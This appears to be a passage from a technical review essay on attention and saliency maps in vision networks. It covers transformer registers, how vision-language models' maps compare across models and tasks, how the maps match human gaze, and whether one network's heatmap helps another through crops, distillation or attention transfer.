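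The remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The network can store its summaries there, and it discards the registers at the end. The unusually long patch tokens disappeared in all three kinds of model, and accuracy stayed about the same. On one collection of photographs, a method that finds objects from patch features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

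*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to remove the long tokens from a network that was trained without registers, by editing the activity of the neurons that create them.

Deciding which networks need a remedy is harder, because typical token length varies between models. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff by hand for DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the longest 2% of each model's tokens as outliers. Every model then has outliers by definition, so researchers have to check whether these tokens behave differently from the rest.

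Registers don't correct the other internal maps. In tests by Shi and colleagues, registers removed the long tokens, but the label-trained transformer's top patch fell inside the object's box slightly less often, 41.5% of the time with registers and 42.7% without. Registers also affect token decoding inconsistently. Schaffer and colleagues found that A was 41.1% with registers and 63.5% without them for the large DINOv2, but 96.8% with and 75.6% without for the giant version. Each figure comes from one trained model, so variation between training runs could explain some of these differences.

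A cleaner attention map can also leave out most of what the class token uses. Suppose the class token gives 80% of its attention to the registers and 20% to the patches. A heatmap shows only the patches, and rescaling it to a peak of 1 makes it look the same as if the patches had received all the attention.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that something like this happens in large DINOv2 models. They recomputed the last attention layer's output using only the patches or only the registers. In the small and base models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the large and giant models they matched it poorly, and in the giant model the registers matched it better. For one photograph, the giant model's attention map looked clean, but the patch-only output had a cosine similarity of −0.009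 with the full output, so the two were essentially unrelated.

Removing the registers doesn't solve the problem. In the giant model without them, the class token is nearly final before it reaches the last layer, and the residual connection carries it through with only small corrections from the patches. Its information must have come from the image earlier, but the last layer's attention map doesn't show where. Lappe and Giese found no such disconnect between the map and the output in the base model, so its last attention map at least describes where the final output comes from, although by then each patch token may already contain information from elsewhere in the image.

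## Vision-language models: different encoders and different questions

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words. An encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into tokens, a small connecting network translates them for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models*, write this as

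y = L(M(f(I)), T),

where I is the image, T the prompt, f the encoder, M the connecting network and L the language model. The prompt sets the task, so the same weights can describe a photograph, count the people in it or name the colour of a dog's collar.

The encoder f receives only the image, so its attention weights are the same for every question, just as a shared encoder's are the same for every task. A map that changes with the question must come from a later stage, such as the attention from the answer tokens to the image tokens. Both are called "attention maps", so it is easy to mix them when comparing models.

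### Different models on the same image

Zhang and colleagues compared maps from CLIP-L and CLIP-B (the large and base versions of CLIP), SigLIP, and LLaVA, which joins CLIP-L to a language model. They measured the IoU of the top 20%. Since both top fifths are the same size, the IoU also gives the share of one that lies inside the other:

share = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU).

| Maps compared | IoU of the top 20% | Share in common |
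|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP-L | 0.156 | 27% |
| LLaVA and CLIP-L | 0.112 | 20% |
| SigLIP and CLIP-B | 0.095 | 17% |
| Unrelated maps | 0.11 | 20% |

Two of the three pairs agree no better than chance, and the third agrees only slightly better. Elsewhere in the revised Grounding-Driven Attack paper, Zhang and colleagues compared a map of an older attack's changes with a heatmap for 100 photographs. The rank correlation was only 0.05, yet the average IoU was 0.130. Centring could account for the rest of the gap between 0.130 and 0.156.

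Centring makes the two low figures more puzzling, because it should have raised them above chance. The figures may be low because the maps are of different kinds. Zhang and colleagues don't state which kind they drew for each model, or how many images the averages cover. Token decoding tends to mark the background in CLIP, while their caption-based heatmaps tend to mark the main object, so two such maps of the same network could overlap less than expected by chance.

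The disagreement between LLaVA and CLIP-L is the strangest result, because LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP-L. Different encoders therefore can't be the main reason for it, so it must arise after the encoder or from the way the maps were drawn. If CLIP's map shows what its class token attends to, it may be a poor guide to what LLaVA uses, because LLaVA's language model reads many patch tokens and can draw on a patch that the class token ignored.

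A map computed on CLIP may therefore be an unreliable guide for attacking even a model that contains CLIP. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest earlier attack, made on CLIP-L, succeeded against OpenFlamingo 99.8% of the time but against LLaVA only 46.0% of the time, although both models use that encoder.

When Zhang and colleagues also covered most of a dog in one photograph, LLaVA still recognised a dog and its attention map stayed largely the same. They conclude that many patches carry the same evidence, so a leg or an ear is enough. If so, different maps need not mean that two models need different evidence, as with the smallest sufficient regions that SEAMS finds. But the stable map may also mean that attention doesn't follow the visible evidence very closely, and one photograph isn't enough to distinguish these readings.

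### The same photograph under two tasks

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthrige and colleagues (2026) compared maps between tasks and with human gaze. They tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. In the social task, 27 people chose someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to, such as a red truck. The other 22 described the scene.

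The researchers trained four captioning models by pairing each of two encoders with each of two decoders, which generate the words. The encoders are ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. One decoder is an LSTM, an older recurrent design that computes one set of attention weights per word. The other is a four-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer. The researchers also used two large pretrained models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, without further training. For each photograph, they averaged the attention over the words of the answer. For models with many heads, they used the head that best matched human gaze.

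The four captioning models first learned to describe scenes from about 414,000 image-caption pairs, then trained on about 3,400 social captions from 17 other people. Their description maps come from before this second stage and their social maps from after it, so the two maps differ in weights as well as task. Molmo and Qwen3.5 use the same weights for both tasks. The table gives the rank correlation, as reported in the first version of the paper, between each model's two maps of the same photograph.

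| Model | What changes between tasks | Correlation of its two maps |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo | instruction | 0.863 |
| Qwen3.5 | instruction | 0.686 |
| ViT-LSTM | weights | 0.767 |
| CNN-LSTM | weights | 0.745 |
| CNN-Transformer | weights | 0.633 |
| ViT-Transformer | weights | 0.383 |

ViT-Transformer's maps change the most, which Christian and colleagues describe as strong adaptation to the task. They may be right, but further training can move a heatmap even when the task stays the same, as the chest X-ray studies found for new training runs. A useful control would be to continue training on 3,400 more scene descriptions and measure how far the maps drift. Christian and colleagues do not report how the maps for a single task changed with training.

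Molmo and Qwen3.5 are therefore the better test of how the question affects the map. Molmo's map hardly changes, and Qwen3.5's changes somewhat more. Even these changes have no baseline for comparison, and two wordings of the same request might also give slightly different maps. The tasks are also fairly similar, because every photograph contains a person and a general description will usually mention that person too. A question about the floor or the weather might change the map much more.

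Christian and colleagues picked one of Molmo's 784 attention heads because its map resembled human gaze. Other heads might respond more to the question.

When two people look at the same photograph, their gaze maps correlate at 0.247 if one does the social task and the other describes the image, and at 0.284 or 0.262 if both do the same task. Most of the variation is therefore between individuals. Christian and colleagues place the human level of between-task agreement above 0.633 and conclude that the LSTM models adapt less than people do. That level is hard to reconcile with 0.247, but it may come from maps averaged over many people. Averaged maps would be the fairer comparison, since a model's map doesn't contain differences between individuals.

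In this study, Molmo's maps correlate at 0.50 with those of either LSTM model, well below the 0.863 between Molmo's own maps for the two tasks. For Molmo, at least, switching to another model changes the map more than switching tasks, which is the opposite of what Zeng, Gong and Jiang's claim implies. The comparison is rough, because the two correlations were computed on different grids and a network's maps may share a texture that keeps them similar whatever the question.

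Part of the 0.50 comes from the middle of the frame. The average gaze map for the other 199 photographs, which knows nothing about the photograph in question, correlates at 0.55 with CNN-LSTM's maps. For Molmo the figure is probably about 0.3, judging by how much its match with gaze falls when the researchers remove the centre bias. The correlation between maps A and B with the centre map C held constant is

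(r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)),

which comes to (0.50 − 0.55 × 0.3) / √(0.70 × 0.91), or about 0.42. This is only an estimate from averages, but it suggests that the two models agree about more than the centre.

### Matching people's gaze and brain responses

The revised version of the paper includes the same correction for gaze. In the table, 100% is the average agreement between two people.

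| Map | Social | Description | Social, centre removed | Description, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT-LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN-Transformer | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT-Transformer | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| Molmo | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| Average gaze on other photographs | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
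| Outline of the people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

When people describe a scene, their average gaze on other photographs predicts where they look as well as Molmo does and better than the four captioning models do. In the social task, an outline of everyone in the photograph predicts gaze better than every model. A raw score of 89% is therefore less impressive than it looks. All four captioning models still match gaze better than chance after the correction, so they carry some information about the individual photograph.

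With the same encoder, the LSTM decoder scores higher than the transformer decoder in every column, so here too, models with the same kind of encoder can have rather different maps. The encoder matters less, and its effect is less consistent. CNN-LSTM leads ViT-LSTM on the raw description scores but falls behind once the centre is removed. It isn't clear that attention is what makes the LSTM maps more human-like, because the decoders also differ in size and depth, as Christian and colleagues acknowledge.

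The LSTM maps are also almost flat, with attention spread over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 patches, while human gaze concentrates on about 18 in the social task and 26 in the description task. Rank correlation doesn't measure this difference in concentration, so a nearly flat map can score as well as one with a sharp peak. Although their maps don't look like human gaze maps, the LSTM models also came out ahead on five other measures, so the choice of rank correlation doesn't explain their lead.

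A model can apparently need attention even when its map is flat. In another experiment, Christian and colleagues blocked more and more of each model's attention from the left, imitating stroke patients who ignore that side of space. At the last step, every patch received the same weight. This should change an LSTM model's captions very little if its attention was already flat, yet the LSTM captions were among the most altered. One explanation is that the map averages attention over words. In "a dog beside a fence", the attention for "dog" may fall on the left and that for "fence" on the right, and the average then covers both. A heatmap for the whole answer would hide the differences between words that the model needs to write it.

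Christian and colleagues also used the maps to predict brain scans of eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which records brain responses to photographs. The models whose maps best matched gaze did not necessarily predict brain responses best. The decoder had the larger effect on the match with gaze, and the encoder on the match with brain responses. Among the models, Molmo's maps predicted early visual cortex best, at 13.5% of what was predictable for the social task and 12.9% for description. A simple edge detector reached 14.6%, so Molmo's result may reflect edges more than attention to the task.

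Qwen3.5 seems much more sensitive to the question. Its social maps predicted 14.3% in the lateral part of the visual cortex, which responds to objects, faces and bodies, while its description maps reached no more than 3.5% in any region. Christian and colleagues suggest that in the social task the model may track people and the things they attend to. But in this version of the analysis they chose a separate head for each task, so if the two heads differ, some or all of the change could come from the head instead of the question.

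### Does a caption make maps more alike?

Zhang and colleagues conditioned CLIP's map on a caption and compared it with LLaVA's map, finding an IoU of 0.223 and a rank correlation of 0.325. The two maps share about 36% of their top patches, compared with 20% for CLIP-L's ordinary map. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that evidence tied to text is more stable across models than evidence selected using one encoder.

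It is reasonable to expect this because an ordinary encoder map is not tied to a particular object. In a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, it may favour either one. A caption that mentions only the dog ties the map to the dog, and if LLaVA is also writing about the dog, both maps concern the same object. Similarly, the networks had a visible object in common to highlight when the class was in the picture, but not when an attacker had planted it.

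But the caption-based map also uses a different method, Grad-ECLIP, which discounts attention to patches with useless content. This could remove bright spots in the background and bring the map closer to LLaVA's regardless of the caption. The comparison also doesn't show that captions make *encoders* agree with each other, because one of the two maps comes from a full vision-language model that is itself producing text.

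Other work gives some indirect support. Zanca (2024), in *Caption-Driven Explorations*, simulated how people explore a photograph while captioning it. The method shows CLIP an image that is sharp only around one point, then moves that point to wherever the image best matches the caption. With the correct caption, the resulting paths were close to those of people who clicked on parts of the photograph to reveal them. The method relies on CLIP's output, so the oddities of its internal maps matter less, but it compares CLIP with people, not with another model. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, found that CLIP's input gradients agreed better with those of differently built models for attacks developed on real photographs than for attacks developed on noise or an average image.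 This suggests that shared content is a source of agreement, with or without a caption.

A caption probably makes maps more alike when it names the object both models are dealing with. The direct evidence is weak because it comes from one comparison, in which the text and the method of drawing the maps changed together. Even if that comparison is taken at face value, nearly two thirds of each map's top patches are not among the other's.

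A small experiment could separate the two causes. One could draw Grad-ECLIP maps for CLIP-L, CLIP-B and SigLIP using three captions for each photograph, which would be the correct one, one from a different photograph, and "a photo". If the text matters, the models' maps should agree clearly better with the correct caption than with "a photo". If agreement is about the same with all three captions, the improvement came from Grad-ECLIP. If the maps still agree on a dog when the wrong caption mentions a bicycle and the photograph contains only the dog, that would suggest that the models highlight the most prominent object regardless of the text. It would also explain why Molmo's map changed so little between two questions about people.

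## Using one network's heatmap in another network

Two heatmaps that barely overlap can both mark useful evidence. For example, one may highlight a dog's muzzle and the other its ears. Researchers can't tell this from an overlap score, however carefully they set the chance level, so some have tested whether one network's map is useful to another. They either show the second network only the highlighted pixels or train it to copy the map.

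### Classifying what another network highlights

In *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) extracted the parts of each photograph that one network's map marked as important and passed them to networks with other designs. To extract these parts, they multiplied each photograph by its map, which darkens the unimportant pixels. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and a version of Soundness Saliency. Soundness Saliency looks for a mask that lets the network recognise the photograph even when pixels from another, randomly chosen photograph fill everything outside the mask.

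The maps came from EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, and from a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives each classifier's accuracy on whole photographs and on the cut-outs.

| Map drawn from | Classified by | Whole image | Soundness Saliency cut-outs | Grad-CAM cut-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B7 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 58.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B6 | 75.9% | 73.6% | 55.7% |
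| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B5 | 77.3% | 73.8% | 57.2% |
| ViT | ViT | 89.9% | 88.8% | 58.6% |
| ViT | EfficientNet-B6 | 75.9% | 71.9% | 44.2% |
| ViT | EfficientNet-B5 | 77.3% | 73.1% | 43.5% |

With Soundness Saliency, the ViT loses about 1 point on its own cut-outs, and the two EfficientNets lose about 4 on the same cut-outs. Moving from a transformer to a convolutional network therefore increases the loss by only about 3 points. The experiment did not test the ViT on EfficientNet's cut-outs.

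Grad-CAM's cut-outs cause much larger losses. EfficientNet-B7 loses about 20 points on cut-outs from its own map, and the other two EfficientNets lose about as many on the same cut-outs, so the change of network is not the main reason. Grad-CAM seems to remove something that all three networks depend on. This could be the object's surroundings, or it could just be brightness, since a pixel with a score of 0.3 keeps only 30% of its value.

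The SEAMS experiments did not show whether one network could use another's smallest sufficient region. Here, the EfficientNets could mostly use the regions that were sufficient for the ViT.

The strength of this result depends on the size of the cut-outs, which Kadir and colleagues don't report. If a map keeps 90% of a photograph, almost any network will still classify it correctly, whether or not the two networks rely on the same parts. A map from a different photograph would have been a good control, since it would keep a similar amount of the image but the wrong parts.

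The outline of a cut-out can also reveal the object's class. If a mask follows the edge of a fish exactly, a network may recognise the silhouette even if everything inside it is grey. The difficulty of the photographs matters too. Kadir and colleagues describe theirs as particularly difficult, but they link to Imagenette, a repository whose main set has ten easily recognised classes. The repository also offers a harder set of dog breeds, and it isn't clear which set they used.

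### Crops chosen by DINO

A fixed-size crop avoids the problems of area and outline. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) took the attention weights from the last layer of DINO, a transformer trained without labels, and found the patch with the highest weight in any attention head. They cropped a 48 × 48 pixel square around that patch and gave only the square to ResNet-50.

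In this test, the square covers 2,304 of the 110,592 pixels in each 288 × 384 image, which matches the reported 2.1%. The same square would cover 4.6% of the 224 × 224 images used in the study's other experiments.

Dallain and colleagues compared DINO's crops with crops from the middle of the image and from random places. They also tried two models of human gaze. GBVS is an older method that detects contrasts in simple features such as colour, and UNISAL is a neural network trained on recordings of where people look. The test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class.

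ResNet-50 was most accurate on DINO's crops, followed by UNISAL's, central crops, GBVS's and random crops. Dallain and colleagues plot the accuracies without giving the numbers, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps. GBVS's crops did better than random ones but worse than always cropping the center, so their advantage over random crops is weak evidence that GBVS finds informative regions.

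In a second test, DINO's own classifier was given up to ten squares of each photograph, one after another. Choosing the squares from DINO's attention gave accuracy about 5 points higher than choosing them from either gaze model. But choosing them from the attention in DINO's first layer worked worse than choosing at random, so a map is not useful just because it comes from attention weights.

UNISAL predicts human gaze better than DINO's attention does, but ResNet-50 benefited more from crops based on DINO's attention. Matching gaze well therefore doesn't guarantee that a map will help another network, so that needs to be tested directly. Training data may explain some of DINO's advantage, because DINO learned from ImageNet photographs, while UNISAL used them only to pretrain part of its network.

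The test shows that ResNet-50 can use the region DINO picks, but not whether it relies on that region when it has the whole photograph. Dallain and colleagues conclude that DINO's maps are not specific to one model, but they did not test crops chosen from ResNet-50's own heatmap. If those crops gave much higher accuracy, DINO's map would be useful to ResNet-50 but would not accurately describe which regions ResNet-50 relies on.

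### Exchanging maps with people

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested networks' maps on people and people's maps on networks. The study included 79 experiments and 7,810 participants, but only 25 photographs. Most of the experiments repeat three tasks for each photograph: rating how recognisable small patches are, noticing whether a dot has moved, and remembering where a dot was. Langlois and colleagues added existing eye-tracking data from three viewing tasks and combined all six human maps of each photograph into one.

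The study then compared the combined maps with heatmaps from five network designs and several drawing methods. The best match (correlation 0.71) came from guided backpropagation, averaged over noisy copies of the image, on AlexNet, an early, simple convolutional network. Methods based on guided backpropagation averaged 0.51, while Grad-CAM and its relatives averaged 0.27.

The drawing method explained 35.9% of the variation in how well the networks' maps matched people's, the architecture 25.3%, and the training photographs 1.5%. The training collections included both objects and scenes, so teaching a network to name scenes instead of objects apparently made little difference. These figures don't measure how well the networks' maps matched each other.

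The correlation of 0.71 is also weaker evidence of shared learning than it seems. Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, so its maps follow visible objects and edges, as people's maps do. Langlois and colleagues report that the network maps predicted people's choices "just as well as" GBVS and a similar method, neither of which learns to recognise anything.

Their next experiment tested more directly whether people could use the maps. They multiplied grey versions of the photographs by AlexNet's maps, showed each result for 200 milliseconds, and asked people to choose the words that described it. As a control, they masked photographs with maps made from other photographs. People did better with the correct map for all three methods of making the maps. Guided backpropagation, whose maps had most closely matched people's maps, also helped them most.

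The mismatched maps make this a stronger test than the one with EfficientNet because they control for how much of the image a typical mask reveals. However, they don't control for the mask's shape. If a map traces the outline of a dog, a person could recognise the dog from the map alone, and a map of a chair laid over the dog would add a misleading outline. Showing people each map over a plain grey square would measure how well they can recognise objects from the maps alone.

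In the opposite direction, Langlois and colleagues masked photographs with the human maps and gave them to the networks. They took the class each network had ranked first for the whole photograph and found its rank r among the N classes after masking. The score was

N / (r + N).

For a network with 1,000 classes, the score is 0.999 if the class stays first and 0.91 if it falls to 100th place. If masking made the ranking random, the average would be about ln 2, or 0.69, so even a fairly high score can mean that the network no longer recognizes the object. Langlois and colleagues compared correct masks with mismatched ones, so they did not have to interpret the raw score. The correct masks scored higher on average for every type of human map.

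People's gaze can also guide a network during training. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Khan and colleagues, 2019) trained networks' attention to match human gaze, or replaced it with gaze. Networks whose attention was closer to gaze were better at outlining the most eye-catching object and at telling similar classes apart. Forcing a match brought little improvement in recognising actions in videos. The outlining result is unsurprising, since people's gaze already nearly marks the eye-catching object. The action result suggests that a map can describe human attention well and still be of little use to a network.

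### Training a small network to copy a larger one

A network can also learn from another network's map. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, trained a small convolutional network, the student, to classify images and at the same time imitate the heatmaps of a larger trained network, the teacher. Their main kind of map shows where a layer is active. If Aᵏ is feature map k, the score at each position is

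Σₖ (Aᵏ)².

The score depends only on how strongly the layer responds at that position, not on which features are active. It also isn't specific to any class, so the resulting map is cruder than Grad-CAM's.

Let Sⱼ and Tⱼ be the student's and the teacher's maps at layer j, each written as a list of numbers. The student's training minimises

L = L_class + (β/2) Σⱼ ‖ Sⱼ/‖Sⱼ‖ − Tⱼ/‖Tⱼ‖ ‖,

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss and β sets how much the copying counts. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength. The distance between two maps of length 1 is √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine similarity, so this term rewards a high cosine. It is 0 for maps of the same shape and 0.28 for maps with a cosine of 0.96.

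The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. WRN-16-2 is a residual network with 16 layers and a width factor of 2, and NIN is an older convolutional design. Each figure is the median of five runs with different seeds.

| Student and teacher | Student alone | Copying maps | Copying all activations | Copying answers | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
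| thin NIN, wide NIN | 9.38% | 8.93% | 9.05% | 8.55% | 7.28% |
| WRN-16-1, WRN-16-2 | 8.77% | 7.93% | 8.51% | 7.41% | 6.31% |
| WRN-16-1, WRN-40-1 | 8.77% | 8.25% | 8.62% | 8.39% | 6.58% |
| WRN-16-2, WRN-40-2 | 6.31% | 5.85% | 6.24% | 6.08% | 5.23% |

Copying the teacher's maps helps every student, and it helps more than copying the full activations, even though the activations contain all the information in the maps. A small network may be able to learn where its teacher responds without being able to reproduce each feature. In two of the four teacher-student pairs, copying the teacher's probabilities for all ten classes works better than copying its maps.

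The gains carry over to larger photographs. On ImageNet, ResNet-18's error fell from 30.4% to 29.3% when it copied ResNet-34's maps. It fell from 28.5% to 27.0% on bird species and from 28.2% to 27.1% on indoor scenes. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's table, copying maps ties with copying answers on the birds and does better on the scenes, where copying answers gives 28.1% error. Their written summary has this reversed, with copying maps much better on the birds and equal on the scenes.

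They also tried copying the teacher's input gradient in a small network without batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training). Each result comes from a single run.

| Addition to the training loss | Needs a teacher | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 13.5% |
| Keep the gradient small | no | 12.5% |
| Copy the teacher's gradient | yes | 12.1% |
| Make the gradient match that of the mirrored image | no | 11.8% |
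| Copy the teacher's activation map | yes | 11.2% |

Copying the teacher's gradient helps less than a rule about mirror images that requires no teacher, so most of the gain might come from steadier gradients rather than from the content of the teacher's map. Copying the activation map helps more than any of the rules without a teacher, but Zagoruyko and Komodakis did not test a student that copies the teacher's map of the wrong photograph.

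A student that gains from copying the teacher's map must have had a different map for at least part of its training, because the copying term is zero and has no effect when the two maps match. This counts against Zeng, Gong and Jiang's claim that networks with the same task share their heatmaps regardless of architecture. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 even belong to the same family and learned from the same photographs.

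An untrained student's map differs from its teacher's, and might have come to match it later without copying. On ImageNet, however, Zagoruyko and Komodakis added the loss term for copying only at epoch 60 of 100, so ResNet-18's map still differed from the teacher's after much of its training. They also show examples from the indoor scenes in which the student's final maps look more like the teacher's after copying. In their comparisons of ImageNet classifiers, the maps of more accurate networks had peaks that those of less accurate ones lacked. Similar accuracy, as well as a shared task, may therefore be one reason some networks' maps agree.

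### Copying attention between transformers

Attention weights are part of a transformer's computation, so copying them into another network changes how that network processes an image. Researchers usually pre-train a network on a general task, then fine-tune all its parameters on the task of interest. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the benefit of pre-training comes from the attention weights.

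Li and colleagues compared this with two ways of giving a new student only the teacher's attention. In *Attention Copy*, the teacher processes every image alongside the student, and the student uses the teacher's attention weights directly. In *Attention Distillation*, the student computes its own attention weights but learns to match the teacher's. The loss is

L = L_class + λ Σ H(t, s), with H(t, s) = −Σᵢ tᵢ log sᵢ,

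where t and s are the teacher's and the student's attention weights for one token in one head, and the first sum runs over tokens, heads and layers. If the teacher splits its attention 0.7 and 0.3 between two patches, H is 0.61 when the student does the same and 0.95 when it reverses the split.

The main teacher was a large ViT trained as a masked autoencoder (MAE) to fill in missing parts of images. The table gives accuracies for this and other teachers. Of the others, MoCo-v3 learned from different views of the same image, and FLIP learned from captions. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals.

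| Teacher and task | Student from scratch | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation | Fine-tuning the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, large, ImageNet | 83.0% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| FLIP, large, ImageNet | 83.0% | 86.6% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| MoCo-v3, large, ImageNet | 83.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| MAE, base, ImageNet | 82.5% | 82.0% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| MAE, large, iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 75.9% |
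| Random weights, large, ImageNet | 83.0% | 72.7% | 76.3% | not applicable |

With the main teacher, distilling attention matches fine-tuning, although the student starts with no learned features. Copying attention from a control teacher with random weights leaves the student much worse than one trained from scratch, so the benefit depends on what the teacher learned.

Copying doesn't always help, though. Attention Copy scores half a point below training from scratch with either MoCo-v3 or the base-sized MAE. Li and colleagues say copying achieves most of the benefit for each pre-training method, which doesn't fit the MoCo-v3 result.

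Copying also falls behind fine-tuning when the images change. When the MAE teacher was trained on COCO's everyday scenes instead of ImageNet, copying gave 83.1% on ImageNet and fine-tuning gave 85.2%. On iNaturalist, both kinds of copying were far better than starting from scratch but more than six points worse than fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the distilled student reached 54.3% and the fine-tuned network 56.5%, although they were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The teacher's features therefore matter more when the photographs are unfamiliar.

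The distilled student's features differed from the fine-tuned network's about as much as those of a student trained from scratch did, and averaging the predictions of the distilled and fine-tuned networks raised accuracy to 86.3%. Two transformers can therefore have similar attention weights but compute quite different features.

These results don't show that a heatmap is enough to transfer what a network has learned. Li and colleagues estimate that the large ViT has about 10 million attention weights per image, across all tokens, heads and layers. The usual heatmap keeps only the class token's weights in one layer, averaged over heads, which leaves 196 numbers for a 14 × 14 grid. Zagoruyko and Komodakis transferred something much closer to an ordinary heatmap, and their gains were smaller.

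### When a transformer can't use another's attention

*Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 transformer families. The student always had the standard ViT design. Teachers from seven families, including MAE, DINO and DeiT, improved it. Teachers from the other four (CLIP, BEiTv2, and DINOv2 with and without registers) made it perform worse than a student trained from scratch.

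The largest loss, 5.1 points, comes from a different kind of copying. Qin and colleagues describe Attention Copy as copying the weights that compute queries, keys and values, then freezing them. A student with its own features will compute different attention maps from those weights. Yet Qin and colleagues later state that the student's attention maps are the teacher's "by construction", which would be true of Li and colleagues' method but not of the one they describe.

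The distillation results are easier to compare. After 20 epochs, a small student reached 63.1% when trained from scratch, 75.6% with a DeiT teacher and 61.7% with a DINOv2 teacher. In tests with two families of helpful teachers and two of harmful ones, the split remained after 100 epochs and on other photographs.

Qin and colleagues trace the failures to components that the standard student lacks. DINOv2, for example, multiplies each layer's output by learned factors, and BEiTv2 also adjusts attention according to the distance between patches. When they gave the student its teacher's components with random starting values, all four harmful families became helpful. The components did not raise accuracy by themselves. In the small DINOv2 design, they lowered the accuracy of training from scratch from 63.1% to 60.1%.

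This is good evidence that a map's usefulness can depend on architecture even when the task and photographs stay the same. With the standard design, the student matched the teacher's attention almost perfectly in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three, which suggests that the attention was hard to copy. But transferring only DINOv2's early layers, which the student could match, still gave no benefit, so the student seems to have had trouble using the teacher's attention as well as copying it.

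How well a teacher's attention map located the object did not predict whether the map would help the student. Qin and colleagues measured how well a box drawn from each teacher's final attention map matched the object's true box. DINO scored 79.9%, DINOv2 69.8%, CLIP 68.9% and DeiT 51.6%, although DeiT was a helpful teacher. Adding BEiTv2's components made its attention useful to the student but lowered the student's own box score from 68.2% to 51.6%. How good a map looks to a person as an explanation may therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps another network.

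### One map for every classifier

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, looked for a map that would mark all the evidence any classifier could use. To show why such a map is needed, they describe an artificial dataset in which every image is two identical copies of a smaller picture, side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another uses only the right. They are equally accurate, but their maps don't overlap. A map of all the useful evidence should cover both copies.

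An ordinary method finds the map m that most confuses one classifier f when the marked pixels disappear. Żołna and colleagues average over all classifiers instead:

m = argmax E_f[S(m, f)].

The score S(m, f) is high when removing the pixels marked by map m makes classifier f's prediction of the class uncertain, and it falls as the map grows. Without the size penalty, the best map would cover the whole image. The average across classifiers gives more weight to those that make fewer errors.

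Nobody can compute this average over all possible networks, so Żołna and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier and a map-drawing network together. The classifier is trained on whole photographs and on photographs with the marked pixels removed. The map-drawing network learns to mark pixels whose removal confuses the current classifier or, in some versions, an earlier one. If the map covers a dog's muzzle, the classifier learns to use the ears, so the map has to expand to cover the ears too.

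The new maps were tested on 37 classifiers. Twenty were ResNet-50s with different seeds, and the rest were other ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets. The pixels marked by each map were removed and filled in from their surroundings, which made it harder to recognise an object from the outline of the hole. The classifiers found these images harder than images made with maps trained to confuse one fixed classifier. The new maps also located objects better, reducing the share of photographs with a wrong bounding box from 53.5% to 36.1%.

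The result supports the claim that the maps cover evidence useful to many networks, but it doesn't show that the networks share a heatmap. If they did, a map learned from one fixed classifier should have confused the others just as well. The broad map works because it covers several regions that a given network may use. The Everywhere Attack works on the same principle.

### When a shared map stops explaining a network

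In the example with two copies, the shared map marks both halves of the image. It shows exactly where the evidence lies, but it is half wrong as an explanation of the classifier that uses only the left half, because covering the right half would not change that classifier's answer. Researchers can check any shared map by covering each highlighted part separately and seeing whether the network's score falls.

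This check can mislead when either of two parts is enough for recognition. Suppose a network recognises a dog from its muzzle or its ears. Covering only one may leave the score unchanged, although the network uses both. One would also have to cover both together and try each by itself. If a classifier ignores the right half altogether, that half would have no effect in any combination.

A second check is to replace the network and see whether the map changes. Once trained, Żołna and colleagues' map-drawing network receives only the photograph, so its map can't change with the classifier. If one classifier recognised horses by their shape and another by a photographer's watermark, both would get the same map for a given photograph, even though they would fail on different images. The map would also stay the same if the classifier's weights were scrambled, so such a method would fail that test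 too.

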